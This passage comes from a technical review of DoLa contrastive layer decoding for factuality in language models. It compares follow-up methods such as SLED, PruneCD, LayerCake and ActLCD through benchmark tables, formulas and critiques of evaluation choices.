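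| Qwen3, 35 of 36 | raw | 0.2 | 2 | 198 | −196 |
| Qwen3, 24 of 36 | raw | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | +4 |

Huang and colleagues report a best acceptable net gain of 2 to 4 answers. The Mistral setting with a net gain of 6 broke the 97% rule because it lost 16 correct answers. The collapse at Qwen3's layer 35 may be due to scale, because the normalised version at the same layer and strength lost nothing.

A larger comparison in the paper subtracted the output of the layer two below the last, with greedy decoding as a control. In this comparison, an error also counted as removed if the model hedged or declined to answer. The net gain was 34 on Mistral, against 21 for the control; 2 on Tulu 3, a tuned Llama 3.1 model, against −3; and 14 on Llama 3.1 8B, against 17. On Qwen3, the subtraction spoiled 117 correct answers, for a net loss of 83. The paper's headline figure for DoLa, an 8.3% reduction in confident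 errors, comes from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which this comparison omits.

These results are a poor guide to DoLa's effect on ordinary answers because they cover only the most confident answers, and because the tested method lacks DoLa's threshold, which might have prevented some of the losses.

### Earlier results on fine-tuned models

Da Silva and colleagues cite two earlier papers as finding little or no improvement from DoLa on fine-tuned models. One, by Pan and colleagues (2024), is about LISA, a way to fine-tune models with less memory. Da Silva and colleagues quote no DoLa figures from it. The other, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), has more varied results than that description suggests.

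Tian and colleagues used DoLa as a baseline for their own training method. They had models with 7 billion parameters write short biographies and answer medical questions. GPT-3.5 split each response into claims, and a smaller model checked them against Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of correct claims, first without DoLa and then with it.

| Model | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
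| Llama 1, fine-tuned for the task | 56.8 → 75.4 | 63.0 → 57.6 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned for the task | 70.1 → 69.6 | 63.5 → 69.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 74.8 → 80.2 | 63.6 → 58.2 |
| Llama 1, trained for factuality | 81.2 → 86.4 | 70.7 → 76.7 |
| Llama 2, trained for factuality | 89.5 → 86.5 | 78.3 → 79.4 |

With DoLa, accuracy rose in six of the ten comparisons and fell in four. The largest gain, in Llama 1's biographies, came partly from making fewer claims. The biographies had about 16 claims with DoLa instead of 26, and the number of correct claims fell from 13.8 to 11.8. The tests covered 59 people and 50 medical conditions, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences, so the smaller ones may be noise.

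### Did tuning remove the gain?

Sun suggests that instruction tuning already provides much of the benefit a method like DoLa could add by adjusting probabilities. Confidence figures from Huang and colleagues suggest one possible mechanism. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 6% of the base model's answers had an average token probability of at least 95%, compared with 25% for the tuned version. DoLa's threshold leaves little to change in such answers. But three-quarters of the tuned model's answers fell below that level, and chain-of-thought prompting corrected many errors.

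It is at least as likely that newer models had little to gain from DoLa even before instruction tuning. In the ten-model replication, DoLa did not improve the base version of Llama 3 8B, from which Meta made Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *LayerCake* (2025), which proposes a different layer-contrast method, also reports that DoLa barely changed scores on a model listed as LLaMA3-8B, with MC1 going from 34.7 to 34.2 and MC2 from 64.1 to 64.6. Those are multiple-choice scores, though, while the test on the tuned model used written answers.

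*Retrieval-augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (2025) reports results for written answers to TruthfulQA. DoLa added nothing on Qwen2.5-3B, 1.0 point on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.2 points on a Mistral 7B model. The model names don't show whether these were base or tuned versions, so the results fit either explanation.

The layer measurements by Huang and colleagues also count against tuning as the main cause. In Mistral-7B, the first token of confident answers settled at around layer 27 or 28 of 32, both before and after tuning. This resembles the late rise that Da Silva and colleagues blamed for DoLa's failures. The similarity is relevant to the doubt about Da Silva and colleagues' unnormalised early exits, because the main text of *The Alignment Paradox* describes normalising each vector first. However, a formula in its appendix omits that step.

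Fine-tuning doesn't always remove DoLa's effect. In the biography results, DoLa raised Llama 1's score by 18.6 points after fine-tuning. A direct test of how tuning changes the effect would run DoLa on the base and tuned versions of one model, with the same questions and judge. Sun lists the Llama 3 8B base model among the study's five models but reports no results for it.

Even the 2026 papers use older models. Sun tested DoLa on a model from 2024, and the newest model in the layer-subtraction tests is Qwen3, from 2025. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes another way to choose the premature layer, uses models from the first LLaMA to Llama 3.2. None of these experiments tests DoLa on an open-weight model released in 2026, or on one that reasons at length before answering.

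## Later decoding methods that build on DoLa

Since 2024, researchers have proposed several decoding methods that build on DoLa, each trying to fix a particular weakness in it. Some use many early layers instead of one. Others contrast the model with a damaged version of itself. Still others drop DoLa's subtraction and look at how evidence for each token is spread across layers or across the prompt. The papers generally report better results than greedy decoding and DoLa, but most of those results come from the methods' own designers, and some of the comparisons put DoLa at a disadvantage.

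### Using many early layers

For each token, DoLa uses one premature layer from a range the user must choose beforehand. Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), at Duke University and Google Research, developed SLED (Self Logits Evolution Decoding), which compares the final layer with every earlier one. They reason that training pushes the final layer towards the truth, so the change from an early layer to the final one should point roughly towards the right answer.

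Let $z_n$ be the logits from layer $n$, $q_n$ the probabilities they give, and $N$ the final layer. For each new token, SLED takes these steps.

1. Subtract each early layer's logits from the final layer's, which shows how much each token rose or fell.

2. Compare this change with the shift that would make layer $n$ certain of token $i$. That shift is $e_i - q_n$, where $e_i$ gives token $i$ a probability of 1 and every other token 0. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles:

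$$c_i^{(n)} = \cos\big(z_N - z_n,\; e_i - q_n\big)$$

3. Set negative similarities to zero, square the rest, add up each token's squares over all early layers, and divide by the total for all tokens. The result is a probability distribution, $p$, which the paper treats as the model's latent knowledge.

4. Move the final logits towards that estimate. At a temperature of 1, the update is

$$\tilde z_N = z_N + \eta\,(p - q_N)$$

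The user sets $\eta$, the evolution rate. To save time, SLED updates only the tokens with the highest final logits and gives all others a very low score.

The table applies this to the earlier question about the capital of Washington State, using invented logits, one early layer, a three-token vocabulary and a rate of 2.

| Token | Early logit | Final logit | Similarity | Estimate $p$ | Final layer | SLED |
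|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 2 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Olympia | 0 | 2.8 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Oslo | 0 | −2 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Olympia ranks first because its score rose the most, much as it would under DoLa. But DoLa replaces the final layer's scores with log ratios, whereas SLED keeps the scores and adds a limited correction. At a rate of 2, no logit can move by more than 2, so a token can't overtake one that is more than about 55 times as probable.

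SLED can also count an early layer's prediction in a token's favour, where DoLa would count it against. If layer $n$ already ranks a token highly, the shift from that layer's prediction to certainty in the token is short. Cosine similarity divides by the length of this shift, which can raise the token's score. *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) describes the method more simply, as a weighted average of every layer's prediction. Its example is a word problem about six toys at 10 tokens each with a 10% discount. After "6 x 10", the model tends to write "=", but many intermediate layers predict another "x", which would allow the discount to be applied.

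The 2024 results below are percentages for greedy decoding, DoLa and SLED, in that order.

| Model | FACTOR, Wikipedia | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.2 / 62.5 / 67.3 | 24.0 / 32.3 / 52.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.7 / 57.1 / 70.9 | 23.3 / 30.1 / 33.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56.8 / 56.7 / 64.7 | 38.7 / 45.8 / 55.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 59.5 / 61.1 / 67.2 | not given |
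| Gemma 7B | 60.4 / 36.1 / 65.6 | not given |

DoLa's collapse on Google's Gemma 7B probably comes from its settings. Zhang, Juan and colleagues let DoLa choose from all early layers, although they acknowledge that on Llama 2 7B this works less well than using only the lower half. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* reports 63.3% for DoLa with Gemma 7B on the same benchmark, using a selected range of layers that leaves out layer 0. Layer 0 is a poor choice for Gemma, which uses the same matrix for input and output. The SLED table doesn't show how well DoLa can perform once someone has chosen a range, though it is fair to count the need to choose one as a weakness of DoLa.

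In one fairer comparison in the paper, Zhang, Juan and colleagues tried eight repetition penalties for both methods on StrategyQA with Llama 2 13B. DoLa's best score was 67.2%, with a penalty of 1.2, and SLED's was 69.4%, with a penalty of 1.02.

In their September 2025 report for Google Research, Rashtchian and Juan say that SLED improved the accuracy of Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Mistral models by up to 16% over both ordinary decoding and DoLa on two difficult datasets. Both also co-wrote the SLED paper, so this isn't an independent test. They report that SLED takes about 4% longer than DoLa, but the slowdown from ordinary decoding is larger. In the 2024 timings, a setting that was 4% slower than DoLa on Llama 2 7B was 32% slower than greedy decoding. On the 70B model, the same setting was 70% slower than greedy decoding, because both SLED and DoLa had to process every early layer.

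DeLTa (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) also uses many layers, but it fits a straight line to each token's logits from lower to higher layers and adjusts the token's probability according to the trend. The line depends less on any one unusual layer than DoLa's comparison of two layers does. The largest reported gains over the baseline are 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA and 7.3% on GSM8K.

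### Replacing a nearly blank early prediction

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, argue that the premature layer often gives DoLa almost nothing to subtract. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and measured the entropy of its predictions, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability. Entropy averaged 1.37 for the full model and 11.75 for the premature layer, close to the 11.76 that would result from spreading the probability evenly over Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens. On average, fewer than one of the premature layer's top 25 tokens was also in the full model's top 25.

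PruneCD gets its weaker prediction by removing a few layers from the middle of the model and running the remaining ones to the end. To choose them, Yu and colleagues remove one layer at a time, see how far the TruthfulQA MC1 score falls, and prune the layers that matter most. The pruned model had an entropy of 2.27 and shared 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full one. PruneCD then scores each token that passes the plausibility threshold by

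$$\log q_{\text{full}}(x) - \lambda \log q_{\text{pruned}}(x)$$

with a strength $\lambda$ of 1.0 to 1.5 on TruthfulQA and 0.1 to 0.3 on other question-answering tasks.

The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as percentages. It includes Activation Decoding and END, two entropy-based methods discussed below.

| Measure | Greedy | DoLa | Activation Decoding | END | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
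| TruthfulQA, true | 88.9 | 79.1 | 83.7 | 86.7 | 92.8 |
| TruthfulQA, informative | 42.0 | 66.5 | 54.3 | 47.7 | 85.2 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 38.6 | 38.7 | 36.3 | 40.0 | 42.8 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.4 | 36.9 | 37.6 |
| StrategyQA | 75.4 | 73.4 | 75.7 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 77.6 | 81.4 |

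The very large gain in informative answers is partly due to how the judge scores them. Yu and colleagues explain that PruneCD often makes the model write "I have no comment" followed by a short reason, and that the judge counts such an answer as both true and informative. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which test factual recall, PruneCD gained about half a point. Its 4.3-point gain on GSM8K is more impressive, and it held when Yu and colleagues fixed the settings in advance, but GSM8K tests arithmetic reasoning more than factual recall.

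The flat early-layer predictions may also have a simpler cause than Yu and colleagues suggest. For written answers, they ran DoLa with the Hugging Face code, which omits a normalisation step, and this omission alone can flatten early-layer predictions. If they measured entropy with the same code, PruneCD may partly be correcting a fault in the library's version of DoLa.

With DoLa, the share of true answers fell by 10 points and the share of informative ones rose by 24, even though subtracting a nearly flat prediction should barely change the answers. The repetition penalty could be responsible. Under the prompt's instructions, the model should reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain, and a penalty on words already in the text discourages that reply. Yu and colleagues followed DoLa in using a penalty of 1.2 for their method, but don't say whether they also used it for greedy decoding.

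### Early predictions in another language

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping*, found that DoLa doesn't work well on tasks in languages other than English. They trace the problem to a language mismatch between the early layer's prediction and the final one. Suppose a model answering in German still favours English words at the early layer. Subtracting that prediction penalises English words, which were already unlikely, and does little to separate a right German word from a wrong one.

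"Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping" finds that DoLa works poorly on non-English tasks because the early-layer prediction may not yet be in the target language. Its method resembles PruneCD, which came a year later. It skips a set of lower layers and runs the rest of the model, so the weaker prediction still passes through the layers that put it into the target language. The paper proposes two ways of choosing which layers to skip and reports better chain-of-thought accuracy in 11 languages than earlier contrastive methods on multilingual reasoning benchmarks. The finding about language matters beyond this method because the main DoLa benchmarks are all in English.

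### Choosing what to contrast

*LayerCake* produces its weaker prediction by interfering with attention. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the first five attend mostly to punctuation and the marker that opens the text. Over roughly the next dozen, attention shifts to words that carry meaning. The method blocks excessive attention to punctuation in the early layers and interferes with attention to meaningful words in the middle ones. In the paper's example, this makes the model name sumo instead of baseball as Japan's most popular sport. LayerCake then compares the original and disturbed predictions:

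$$(1+\alpha)\log q_{\text{original}}(x) - \log q_{\text{disturbed}}(x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a weight on the original prediction, not DoLa's threshold. When $\alpha$ is zero, the formula becomes the same log ratio as DoLa's, with the disturbed model in place of the premature layer. The paper reports improvements for Llama 2 and Llama 3 on several benchmarks. It gives good evidence that attention to these words matters, because blocking that attention lowers accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. But this doesn't show that the errors caused by blocking resemble the ones the model makes by itself, and the subtraction works only if they do.

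*Attention-Guided Layer Selection* keeps DoLa's subtraction but changes how it picks the premature layer. Its three rules pick the layer whose attention distribution differs most from the final layer's, the layer with the most widely spread attention, or the layer with the most concentrated attention. On LLaMA 7B, the concentrated-attention rule scored 62.8 on MC2, compared with 56.5 for DoLa and 40.4 for ordinary decoding, but its MC1 score of 33.4 was below DoLa's 34.6. On Mistral 7B, the best of the three rules beat DoLa's MC2 score by 0.1 points.

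The differences may be small because the rules often choose the same layer. The paper finds that, on LLaMA 7B, both DoLa and the rule based on different attention mostly choose the shallowest layers available. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where DoLa consistently picked layer 16 from the upper half and layer 0 from the lower. In these models, the supposedly dynamic choice of layer is nearly fixed and depends mostly on the range the user sets.

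### Entropy instead of subtraction

Chen and colleagues proposed Activation Decoding in 2024. It measures how strongly each word in the prompt supports a candidate token at one chosen layer, instead of subtracting a layer as DoLa does. If a few words account for most of the support, the entropy of that support is low, and the method raises the token's probability. The idea is that correct answers tend to have more concentrated support than wrong ones.

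END, from Wu and colleagues in 2025, measures how a candidate token's probability changes across layers. Suppose one token has probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.60 in four successive layers, and another has 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. After each series is rescaled to sum to one, the first has an entropy of 0.24 and the second 1.28. END favours the token with the sharp rise, on the grounds that the probabilities of factual tokens tend to grow this way. It shares the problem that Da Silva and colleagues found with DoLa, because if the probabilities of the true and false answers both rise sharply at the same late layer, both answers have low entropy.

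In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, both methods changed scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions by less than half a point on the 8B model. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Activation Decoding raised the GSM8K score from 66.0% to 68.8%, while END lowered it to 61.8% and DoLa scored 66.4%. Yu and colleagues wrote their own version of END because Wu and colleagues hadn't released their code, so its poor result may not be representative.

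### How much weight to give these comparisons

Authors know their own method best and have good reason to keep adjusting it until it works. The SLED repository uses different SLED settings for TruthfulQA, FACTOR and StrategyQA, but gives DoLa all early layers by default. Yu and colleagues were more careful and searched for good settings for every method. However, they tried only two layer ranges for DoLa, while for PruneCD they varied both the number of pruned layers and the strength of the contrast.

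The TruthfulQA multiple-choice scores have another problem, because leaving out the softmax rewards long answers. In their work on SLED, Zhang, Juan and colleagues don't say whether they applied it, but their scoring follows the original DoLa code, and their baselines look too high. With ordinary decoding, they report an MC2 of 59.4 for Llama 2 7B and 63.0 for Llama 3 8B. Da Silva and colleagues measured 43.4 and 48.8 with softmax, but 61.8 and 64.9 in their length-bias check without it. Because the scores without softmax are much closer to theirs, Zhang, Juan and colleagues may have left it out for every method, including greedy decoding. LayerCake's baseline of 64.1 for a model listed as LLaMA3-8B may also have been scored without softmax.

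*Attention-Guided Layer Selection* follows DoLa's evaluation procedure, but the fault seems to affect only its scores for the contrastive methods. It reports an MC2 of 48.0 for Mistral 7B with ordinary decoding, in line with the replication, and 56.3 with DoLa. Da Silva and colleagues found that DoLa gained 0.1 points when they used softmax. PruneCD's paper doesn't mention softmax either, but its DoLa scores show no sign of the fault, since DoLa lowers MC2 on the 8B model from 58.6 to 56.7.

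Scoring written answers avoids the length bias, but the scores depend on the judge. Yu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on TruthfulQA with fine-tuned Llama 2 judges, and greedy decoding scored 59.8. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, and the same model with greedy decoding scored 37.9. Differences in prompts may also have contributed to the gap. Both papers multiply the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones, rather than counting the answers that are both.

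Neither the ten-model replication by Da Silva and colleagues nor Sun's controlled study tested SLED or PruneCD. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) ran SLED and DoLa on Llama models, but its purpose was to study how decoding affects estimates of a model's uncertainty. The most useful outside check on SLED comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a different team from SLED's, who propose a competing method called ActLCD. It uses reinforcement learning to decide at each token whether to contrast layers or decode normally. The ActLCD team updated SLED's official code to run newer models and obtained these scores on written TruthfulQA answers, using the multiplied measure.

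| Model | Greedy | DoLa | SLED | ActLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0 | 40.8 | 27.5 | 44.7 |
| GLM-4 9B | 56.1 | 48.4 | 41.9 | 57.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 37.9 | 51.8 | 38.0 | 57.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 28.1 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 43.4 |

On three of the four models, SLED scored about the same as greedy decoding and well below DoLa, the reverse of the ranking in SLED's own paper. SLED raised GSM8K scores on all four models, but by less than a point each time. The test may have been unfair to SLED in turn, because it used only half of the early layers. The evolution rate may also have been too low, which could explain why the scores were so close to greedy decoding.

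DoLa's gains of 13 to 14 points on three models are harder to attribute to favouritism, because the paper reporting them promotes a rival method. They fit poorly with Sun's finding of no detectable gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. More than half of each gain came from a higher share of informative answers, which again raises the question of whether the repetition penalty contributed, but the share of true answers also rose by 5 to 8 points.
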